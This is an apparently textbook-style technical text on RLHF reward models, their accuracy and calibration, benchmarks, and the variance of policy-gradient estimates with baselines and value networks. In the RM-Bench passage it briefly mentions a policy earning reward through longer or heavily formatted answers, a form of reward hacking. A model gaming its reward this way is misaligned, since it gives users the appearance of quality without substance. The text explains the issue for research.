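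Each gradient step used 64 prompts, and therefore up to 2,304 pairs. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly raised the loss on held-out data. Training for one epoch is still usual, although it isn't always best. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two epochs.

OpenAI trained policies with up to 175 billion parameters but used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for PPO's value network. PPO would also have needed much more compute with them. The 6-billion-parameter models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally good policies. Policy-gradient noise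 doesn't explain every unstable run. Reward models train on fixed completions with fixed labels, so a policy sampling bad completions can't have caused the instability at 175 billion parameters.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen completion gets the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared.

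These figures no longer look low when compared with how often people agree. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a team who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgements made under particular instructions and time pressure, and that reasonable people may disagree. Even a perfect reward model would therefore mispredict some labels.

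A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which labellers agree with each other. If labellers split 75–25 on every pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a given labeller 75% of the time, but two labellers agree only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time.

If labellers are interchangeable and agree 72.6% of the time, the maximum accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting their choices is between 73% and 84%. The maximum is 84% if labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, and 73% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, could therefore be close to this maximum or more than ten points below it. Finding out which would require several labels for each pair.

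The accuracy of Huang and colleagues' reward models rose with size, from 62.8% at 1 billion parameters to 68.9% at 6.9 billion. The validation set was demanding because its summaries came from 241 different pairings of systems, compared with 47 in the training data. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model was right on 77% of one batch but only 51% of another, about the same as guessing.

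Accuracy also varied with the labellers' confidence ratings, which ran from 1 to 9. The largest model was right on 77% of pairs rated 9 and 58% of pairs rated 6, but also on 80% of pairs rated 1, which Huang and colleagues could not explain. The data contain no ratings of 5, so the scale probably runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, with 5 as a tie. If so, the model was most accurate when the labellers were most certain, whichever summary they preferred.

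### What calibration adds

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the difference. If a reward model is calibrated, then among the pairs where it predicts a 75% chance that labellers will prefer a certain response, they prefer that response 75% of the time.

Two reward models can each be right on 75% of pairs but have different losses. If the first always scores the two responses 1.10 apart, it predicts a 75% chance that the higher-scored one is preferred, and its average logistic loss is 0.56. If the second always scores them 4.60 apart, it predicts a 99% chance, and its average loss is 1.16. With the same $\beta$, a PPO policy trained on the second model's scores would also drift much further from the reference model.

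Developers check calibration by grouping pairs by score difference and comparing the accuracy in each group with the logistic curve. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score difference, as it should, but did not follow the curve closely. They thought this was probably because their validation data was varied.

### Changes to the loss

Some developers change the loss to use information that a plain choice leaves out. Labellers may record how much better one answer is, for example by giving one answer 5 out of 5 and the other 2. According to Lambert, the developers of Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin $m$ based on this difference:

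$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-m\big).$$

If the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the plain loss gives the pair a weight of 0.12. With a margin of 3, the weight is 0.73, so training continues to push the two scores apart. However, with a margin, score differences no longer translate directly into choice probabilities. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because its benefit had shrunk as they scaled up.

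Developers can also centre the scores during training by adding a small multiple of $(r_w+r_l)^2$ to the loss, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. The logistic loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the penalty depends only on their sum, so the penalty limits the offset with little effect on the predicted choices. Unlike a constant added after training, the penalty applies to each prompt separately.

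A third change is to keep training the network to predict text, by adding a language-modelling loss to the preference loss. This may preserve language abilities that training on preferences alone could erode. In 2021, OpenAI added a language-modelling loss when training models to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, but Lambert writes that the practice did not become the default. It is more useful if the reward model has to write text before giving a score.

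### Reasoning before scoring

Some newer reward models write an assessment of an answer before judging it. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't, instead of with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Earlier versions kept that likelihood and added a language-modelling loss on assessments written by stronger models, so their quality depended on the quality of those assessments.

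*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry likelihood without needing example assessments for the model to copy. The model reads one answer at a time and writes reasoning about it. The software then adds a question such as "Is this response good?" and takes the model's probability of "Yes" as the answer's strength. The original Bradley-Terry formula converts the two answers' strengths into the probability of the labeller's choice. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the strengths of the chosen and rejected answers, each pair gets a weight of $p_l/(p_w+p_l)$ in the gradient, as in an ordinary reward model.

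Each strength is an average over all the thoughts the model might write, so Feng and colleagues estimate it from four sampled thoughts per answer. They use a policy gradient to improve the thoughts. Training a reward model this way therefore adds sampling noise that an ordinary reward model avoids.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised accuracy from 58.7% to 61.4% on instruction-following pairs and from 77.2% to 81.6% on maths pairs. On dialogue, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.5%, but that is within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test. Without the pairwise weight, accuracy fell to 59.1% on dialogue and 62.1% on maths, well below that of an ordinary reward model that writes no thoughts.

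These results show that the model predicts which answer is preferred more accurately, but they don't show that it produces better policies. Using such a model in PPO would also add noise to the reward, because the same completion can get different scores when the model writes different thoughts. Averaging over several thoughts would reduce this noise but make each score take more compute.

### Benchmarks and current scores

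Developers compare reward models on public benchmarks, and the first widely used one, RewardBench, has become too easy for the best models. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 95.0% on it. RewardBench's prompts also overlapped with training data, and the developers of Skywork, a popular reward model, had to remove 4,957 overlapping training pairs.

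RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category contains prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow". For these, a model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on the new benchmark.

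*Skill-RM* (2026) compares scores as of June 2026 on this benchmark and two others, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model, and JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Reward model | Method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
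| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single score | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Single score | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM-32B | Reasons first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters comes first on two of the three, so reasoning is not necessary for a high score. Its weakest category on RewardBench 2 is precise instructions, at 66.3%. For many of these instructions, developers can instead use a program to check whether a response follows them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines such checks with written criteria and an overall score from a language model, and reports a higher RewardBench 2 total than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's.

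A reward model's average accuracy on RM-Bench can hide poor accuracy on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters that is right on 88.9% of easy pairs but only 42.1% of hard ones, which is below chance. A policy trained on this model's scores could earn reward by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The best recent Skywork model gets 93.5% of the hard pairs right, so better training can largely fix this particular weakness.

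Accurate reward models are usually well calibrated, but not always. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, converted the scores of RewardBench 2 models into probabilities and compared these with how often the models were right. The link between calibration and accuracy was strong for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions, where one small slip can make an answer wrong. These results concern confidence about correct answers and may not carry over to questions on which people disagree. Thies and colleagues leave the effect on trained policies to future work.

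General benchmarks also give little information about individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both answers are good but only one suits a particular user. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored at most 75.9% in any subject area, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored between 67% and 72%. However, the models did not see the user's profile in the main test, so the low scores partly reflect missing information that more training could not have supplied.

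### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 completions, then measured the quality of the picks on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. That quality had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-$N$ sampling.

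For PPO, the link was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, with 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from about 50% to 69% on the benchmark gave similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped, usually because they had started from a different model than the policy or had trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the top model.

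This makes sense because in best-of-$N$ sampling, the reward model only scores completions from a fixed policy. PPO changes the policy to raise those scores, so it keeps producing completions that may be unlike anything in the benchmark. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast a policy learns.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found an even weaker link between reward model accuracy and policy improvement for RLOO, a policy-gradient method without a value network. The experiment trained four policies with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model in place of human judgement to measure improvement. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

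This is partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. If a reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one but gives both a below-average score, training makes both less likely, and the mistake may do no harm. An adjusted measure that ignores such mistakes usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation was still below 0.4. A test closer to the intended use may help, since Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark tracks PPO results better than earlier personalised benchmarks do.

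*R-Align* (2026) describes two language models that act as judges and had similar benchmark scores. Each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on tests of science, coding and instruction following, while the other's results collapsed. The developers could not have told from the benchmark scores or the reward curves which run was going wrong.

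## Why policy-gradient estimates are noisy

Training the policy means changing its parameters $\theta$ so that its average reward rises. For one prompt $x$, that average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where the sum covers every possible completion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ completions of 200 tokens, so no computer can work out the sum or its gradient exactly. PPO and its relatives estimate the gradient from a small sample of completions, and another sample would give another estimate.

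Although the reward model is a neural network, the chain rule cannot trace its score back to the policy's parameters, as it traces the loss in supervised training, because the policy samples each token. A tiny change in the parameters either leaves a sampled token as it was or swaps it for a different one, so the score of a sampled completion has no useful gradient.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Ronald Williams published the usual way round this problem in 1992. The exact gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is a sum over completions but not an average over the policy's samples, so sampling can't estimate it directly. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives

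$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Substituting this into the sum turns it into an average:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

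To estimate the gradient of the expected reward, the software can sample several completions, multiply each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and average the products. Each product is an unbiased estimate, so it is right on average, though any single one may be far off. The gradient of the log-probability points in a direction that makes the sampled completion more probable, and the reward scales the step and sets its sign. The method doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from a program or a person.

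Williams named the method REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, so the original formula already included a way to reduce noise.

### A prompt with two completions

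Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, A and B. The policy has one parameter, a logit $z$, and gives A the probability $\sigma(z)$, so A and B are equally likely at $z=0$. The reward model scores A at $1+c$ and B at $c$. The average reward is $c+\sigma(z)$, and its slope at $z=0$ is 0.25 for every value of $c$.

The log-probability of A has a slope of 0.5, and that of B has a slope of −0.5. A single sample therefore gives an estimate of $0.5(1+c)$ if the policy writes A and $-0.5c$ if it writes B. These average 0.25, the true gradient. They differ by $0.5+c$, and the variance of two equally likely values is the square of half their difference, which here is $(0.25+0.5c)^2$.

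| Offset $c$ | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Variance | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5625 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.5 | −5.0 | 27.6 | 441 |
| 100 | 50.5 | −50.0 | 2,525 | 40,401 |

The last column shows how many samples are needed to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.25, the size of the gradient. With $c=10$, a sample of B gives an estimate 20 times too large and in the wrong direction. Training on that sample makes the worse answer more probable only because its reward is positive. Even an average of 441 samples has the wrong sign about one time in seven.

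The logistic loss does not determine the offset $c$, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still produce gradient estimates whose variances differ by a factor of 441.

An offset of 10 is unusually harmful here because the rewards differ so little. The number of samples needed is the squared ratio of the mean reward to the standard deviation of the rewards, which for $c=10$ is $(10.5/0.5)^2 = 441$. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the typical difference between seeds was 2.4 and the spread within a run was 1.4. An offset of 2.4 with that spread would require only about three samples. The ratio is probably higher for individual prompts, because completions to one prompt tend to get more similar scores than completions to different prompts.

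### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting the mean reward, $c+0.5$, leaves rewards of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The gradient estimate is then 0.25 whichever completion the policy samples, so its variance is zero. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, notes in a footnote that a baseline lowers the variance of the gradient estimate but doesn't change the variance of the rewards.

The subtraction is safe because any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled completion contributes nothing on average:

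$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't alter their total. For the same reason, the extra term from differentiating the logarithm in the KL penalty averages zero. Developers can therefore subtract the penalty, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the reward and treat it as a fixed number.

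*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the baseline may depend on the prompt but must be independent of the sampled completion. If an algorithm samples $N$ completions and subtracts their mean reward from each reward, every reward is partly subtracted from itself, which multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/N$. With two samples in the example, the estimate averages 0.125 instead of 0.25. Leaving a completion's own reward out of its baseline removes the bias.

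The mean reward is not always the best baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, build on an older result that gives the variance-minimising choice for a whole completion:

$$b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2\big]}.$$

The best baseline is a weighted mean of the rewards, in which completions with larger gradients count for more. Suppose the policy now writes A 90% of the time, with $c=0$. The mean reward is 0.9, but the best baseline is 0.1, because the rare completion B has a much larger gradient. Subtracting the mean raises the variance from 0.0009 to 0.058. With $c=10$, subtracting the mean helps again, reducing the variance from 9.2 to 0.058.

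Computing the optimal baseline exactly requires a separate gradient for every completion, so developers generally approximate the mean reward instead. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual baseline isn't guaranteed to lower variance, but defends using it because it does so in practice.

### What noise does to a gradient step

The gradient of a real policy has billions of entries. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures gradient variance by summing the variances of all the entries. This sum equals the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient.

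Whether a variance is large depends on the size of the gradient. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), which studies language-model agents, defines a signal-to-noise ratio for each parameter as the size of the estimate's mean divided by the estimate's standard deviation. In the example with $c=10$ and no baseline, this ratio is $0.25/5.25$, or about 0.05. Averaging $n$ independent samples multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt n$.

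A short calculation shows how noise limits learning. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $V$ the variance of the estimate, $\eta$ the step size and $L$ an upper limit on the curvature of the average reward. The expected gain from one step is at least

$$\eta\,\|g\|^2-\tfrac12 L\,\eta^2\big(\|g\|^2+V\big).$$

As the step grows, the first term raises the bound and the second lowers it, more so when the estimate is noisy. Without noise, the step that maximises the bound is $1/L$. If $V$ is 441 times $\|g\|^2$, the best step and the gain from it are both 442 times smaller. *SPEED-RL* (2025) likewise concludes that a single step brings negligible improvement as the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero.

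High variance doesn't have to make a run collapse. A developer can compensate by lowering the learning rate or sampling more completions, though this makes training slower or more expensive. A run is at risk of collapse when the learning rate is too high for the amount of noise, which can happen partway through if the variance rises and the learning rate does not fall.

### One reward for hundreds of tokens

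A baseline removed all the noise in the two-completion example because the policy made only one choice. In a real completion, the policy makes a choice at every token. Taking the logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the gradient is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The baseline proof applies to each token separately, so every term averages zero given the text before it. Terms for different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, so the average squared length of the sum equals the sum of the terms' average squared lengths. If each token contributes about the same amount, the total grows in proportion to $T$. Li and colleagues compare this to a random walk. REINFORCE then multiplies the whole sum by one reward.

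The example can be extended to a completion of 200 tokens, each a fifty-fifty choice with its own logit. Only the first token affects the reward, which is still $1+c$ or $c$. After subtracting the mean reward, the estimate for the first logit is always exactly 0.25. For each of the other 199 logits, the true gradient is zero, but the estimate is randomly 0.25 or −0.25, depending on whether the token chosen happened to coincide with the higher or lower reward. These logits add a total variance of about 12.4, so averaging 199 samples reduces the overall error to the size of the gradient. Without the baseline and with $c=10$, this takes about 88,400 samples.

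The baseline removes the noise caused by the offset, but it doesn't identify which token produced the reward. Averaging over more completions eventually does, because only the first token's contribution is consistent across them.

Length alone exaggerates the problem, since tokens that the policy is sure of contribute little. Li and colleagues approximate a token's contribution by the squared gradient with respect to the policy's output logits, which has a simple form:

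$$1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. By this measure, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds on average about 4% as much as a fifty-fifty choice. A fine-tuned language model is nearly certain of many of its tokens, which is one reason some researchers reply that gradient variance is modest in RLHF.

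A token can't affect rewards or penalties that came before it, so the algorithm can leave them out of that token's estimate. *Foundations of Large Language Models* explains that this lowers the variance further. In RLHF, it helps only with the per-token KL penalty, because the reward model's score comes after the last token.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that giving each completion a single reward is a structural cause of instability in RLHF. They show that, under certain assumptions, the average squared gradient grows at least linearly with a completion's length, so longer completions have more influence on an update. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using PPO and a reward model fitted to human preferences. Runs that divided the reward among sentences and then among tokens fluctuated less than ordinary PPO across three seeds.

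Dividing the reward directly among tokens was more fragile early in training when the learning rate was high. Coarse credit was therefore probably not the only problem, since the finest division would otherwise have been the most stable. Chen and colleagues suggest that very fine divisions amplify errors in the reward model. Their experiment is evidence that credit assignment affects stability, but it doesn't show that gradient variance was the reason, because they didn't measure it.

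### Noise from the reward and the choice of prompts

Noise in the reward also adds to the variance. If each reward in the two-completion example has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the variance with the ideal baseline rises from zero to 0.25, and the algorithm needs four samples instead of one. Reward models that sample written reasoning before they score an answer have this kind of noise. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores a given answer, so its mistakes are not noise in this sense.

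Different prompts also call for different changes to the policy, so an update depends on which prompts are in the batch. Choi and colleagues separate this effect from the randomness of the completions. If a batch has $B$ completions, with $m$ for each prompt, and the baselines are fixed, the covariance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

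The first matrix describes variation among completions to the same prompt, and the second describes variation among prompts. For a fixed total number of completions, the variance is lowest when each of the $B$ prompts has one completion.

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with automatically checked answers, eight completions per prompt gave noisier gradients than one per prompt, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains. Both settings used baselines computed from eight extra completions, to keep the comparison fair. An algorithm that instead computes its baseline from other completions in the batch has to trade a better baseline against a wider range of prompts.

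### The DPO paper's argument about variance

The best-known theoretical argument that PPO suffers from high variance in RLHF comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who introduced DPO. They start from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Bringing the policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$ means maximising

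$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average of the reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write this objective with an extra term, which normalises the optimal policy so that its probabilities add up to 1. The term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it changes neither the best policy nor the average gradient. But they warn that without it the policy gradient "could have high variance, making learning unstable".

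The two-completion example shows why. If the reference model gives each completion a probability of one half, $c=10$ and $\beta=1$, the normalising term is

$$\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{11}+\tfrac12 e^{10}\big)\approx 10.62,$$

compared with a mean reward of 10.5. Used as a baseline at the start of training, it lowers the variance from 27.6 to 0.004. If a reward model adds an offset to every score for the prompt, the term rises by the same amount, so subtracting it always cancels the offset.

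The normalising term matters even at the end of training. At the optimal policy, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every completion, 10.62 here. The true gradient is zero, and subtracting the normalising term makes every estimate zero as well. Without it, a sample of A gives an estimate of 2.9 and a sample of B gives −7.8, so the policy would keep moving away from the optimum even after finding it.

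Nobody can compute the normalising term exactly for a real prompt, because it sums over every possible completion. Rafailov and colleagues write that a learned value function can replace it but may be hard to train. They describe another practice, subtracting the reward of a human-written completion to the same prompt, as a one-sample estimate of the term. This cancels any reward offset shared by all completions to the prompt, but an unusually good or bad human answer makes a poor baseline.

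The mathematics is sound, but it compares a policy gradient that has the term with one that has no baseline. PPO already has a value network, and any reasonable estimate of the mean reward removes most of the same noise. The argument therefore depends on how badly the value network predicts, and the paper reports no measurement of gradient variance. In its experiment on writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Reward-model error is therefore an unlikely explanation for PPO's weaker result, but the experiment doesn't show that variance is the cause, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

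### How well sampled gradients agree

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made the most detailed early measurements, using PPO and TRPO on simulated robots (*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, 2018). They froze a policy partway through training, estimated its gradient ten times from independent samples and compared the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also approximated the true gradient using ten million observations of the robot's state and action.

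Standard implementations used about 2,000 observations per policy-gradient estimate. On a humanoid robot control task, estimates from that many observations agreed poorly with one another and with the approximate true gradient, and the similarity was sometimes zero or negative. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and declined as training went on, yet the robots kept improving.

The 200-token example helps explain how a policy can learn from such poor estimates. Each estimate in it has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the true gradient, because the random changes to 199 irrelevant logits are together much larger than the useful change to the first. But the first logit moves in the right direction every time, while the changes to the others mostly cancel out over many steps. Low agreement between estimates is therefore weak evidence that training will fail.

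Ilyas and colleagues also found that the value network's predictions were off by about 50%. At the usual sample size, using it as a baseline made the gradient estimates only slightly more consistent than using no baseline. Yet robots trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth of the reward earned by those trained with the value network. Small differences in gradient quality may add up over a long training run, or the value network may help in some way not reflected in the consistency of the gradient estimates.

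RLHF differs from these tasks in several ways, including that it starts from a pretrained policy and scores each completion only once, at the end. Counting individual actions can also overstate the sample size because, as Ilyas and colleagues note, only complete episodes are independent. In RLHF, 2,000 tokens might come from only ten completions of 200 tokens each.

### Removing the baseline for each prompt

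An experiment with image generators comes closer to testing the effect of a reward model's offset. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied DDPO, which trains image models with PPO's clipped update. DDPO records past rewards for each prompt, subtracts their mean from new rewards and divides by their standard deviation. The reward model, HPSv2, scores how much people would like an image.

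With 45 prompts such as "A painting of a squirrel", DDPO trained stably and raised the average reward from 0.286 to 0.340. When it trained on more than 100,000 prompts, the reward on prompts from the training set fell from 0.269 to 0.246, and some images turned into meaningless noise. Each prompt appeared only about five times during training, which was too few to estimate its average reward reliably, so DDPO usually used the average across all prompts instead.

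Deng and colleagues then switched off per-prompt normalisation on the 45 prompts. Training became unstable there too, so it is unlikely that the large set failed only because its prompts were harder. We would expect this from the two-completion example, because an average across prompts can't remove an offset that differs between them.

The result still doesn't isolate the effect of gradient variance. Normalising each prompt's rewards also changes their scale, and Deng and colleagues did not measure the noise in the gradient. Removing the clipping also made the small run unstable, so a good baseline was not enough to keep it stable. Image models produce a picture through a fixed series of denoising steps, so they may respond to gradient noise differently from text models.

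### Direct measurements on language models

Recent measurements on language models come from tasks with automatically checked answers, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This corresponds to $c=0$ in the example, so the measurements don't include the offset that a preference-trained reward model can add.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measured gradient variance with and without a baseline for a new policy-gradient method. The experiment, on two sets of maths problems, used 16 prompts with 512 stored completions each. Each gradient estimate drew between 4 and 128 of these completions per prompt. The baseline lowered the variance throughout, most of all with few completions, but the difference had nearly disappeared at the highest counts. The variance estimates are rough because each used only four batches.

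The paper also reports the variance divided by the squared size of the average gradient, to allow comparison between methods with different objectives. On school maths problems, this ratio fell as the number of completions rose for all three methods tested, including GRPO. More sampling did make the gradient estimate more accurate relative to the gradient's size, as the theory predicts.

An inaccurate baseline adds noise of its own. For a given prompt, if $\mu$ is the mean reward and $b$ the baseline, the average squared difference between reward and baseline is the variance of the reward plus $(b-\mu)^2$. Zeng and colleagues note that even large laboratories often sample 16 or fewer completions per prompt, which makes the mean for each prompt uncertain. They therefore mix it with the average for the whole batch. In the simplest version, the batch average gets a weight of

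$$\lambda=\frac{v}{v+s},$$

where $v$ is the sampling error in the prompts' means and $s$ is how much the true means differ between prompts. They found lower gradient variance than with separate means when training models on maths problems. The gain would probably be smaller with a preference-trained reward model whose offset differs from prompt to prompt, because a large $s$ leaves little weight for the batch average.

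Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking variance to collapse. When they used the mean reward of each group of completions as a baseline, gradient variance was high before the gradient norm surged and the model's performance collapsed. They then tried a baseline that varies by token and gives more weight to completions with larger accumulated gradients. With this baseline, the gradient norm of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed steady past the point where the other methods collapsed. The new baseline also matched the performance of groups of 32 completions while using groups of four.

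These runs used fresh completions for every update, so the clipped update can't explain the collapses. Changing the baseline prevented them, which is better evidence that variance caused them than a correlation between the two. But the new baseline also changes how much credit each token gets, so lower variance may not be the only reason it worked. Measured variance also rises automatically when gradients get larger, and the standard runs had trained well for hundreds of steps before they failed. Something must have changed in the policy by then, and the rising variance may have been partly a symptom of that change.

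## The value network: how PPO reduces the noise, and how that fails

Subtracting one baseline from a completion's reward removes the noise from the reward's offset, but noise remains because each token still gets credit or blame for the effects of all the other tokens. PPO's value network, also called a critic, can reduce this noise too by supplying a separate baseline at every token. This only works if its predictions are good, and several experiments since 2024 have found that they often aren't.

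### What the network predicts

Developers build a value network much as they build a reward model. The network reads the prompt and the completion so far, and predicts the total reward the policy will earn over the rest of the completion. In RLHF, that total is the reward model's score minus the KL penalties on the remaining tokens (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Unlike a reward model, the value network has to give a useful number at every token.

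The network learns from the policy's own completions. If $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and $G_t$ is the total reward that actually followed, training reduces the average of

$$\big(V_t-G_t\big)^2.$$

This squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average return. Suppose the policy, continuing from a half-written answer, earns a return of 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is 0.75. If the policy then improves and earns 1 nine times out of ten from the same text, the best prediction becomes 0.9. The network's target therefore moves with every policy update. *What Broke & Why* points out that when the predictions drift, the advantages drift with them.

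Developers usually give the value network a higher learning rate than the policy so that it can keep up with the policy's changes. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, trained PPO on a reward model fitted to human preferences and set the value network's rate at 3.3 times the policy's. *T1* (2026), which describes PPO training for agents that work in a computer terminal, adds a warm-up. Its developers kept only the value network from a preliminary training run and used it in the main run, so that its predictions were reasonable from the start.

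*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a policy with 7 billion parameters, the value network and its optimiser need another 112 GB of memory.

### From one-step errors to advantages

An advantage estimate says how much better a token turned out than the policy's average at that point. The simplest estimate compares the predictions before and after the token. If $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with token $t$, the one-step error is

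$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t.$$

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, but RLHF normally sets $\gamma$ to 1. Most tokens bring no reward except a small KL penalty, so their one-step error is roughly the change in the value network's prediction. No reward follows the last token, so $V_{T+1}=0$.

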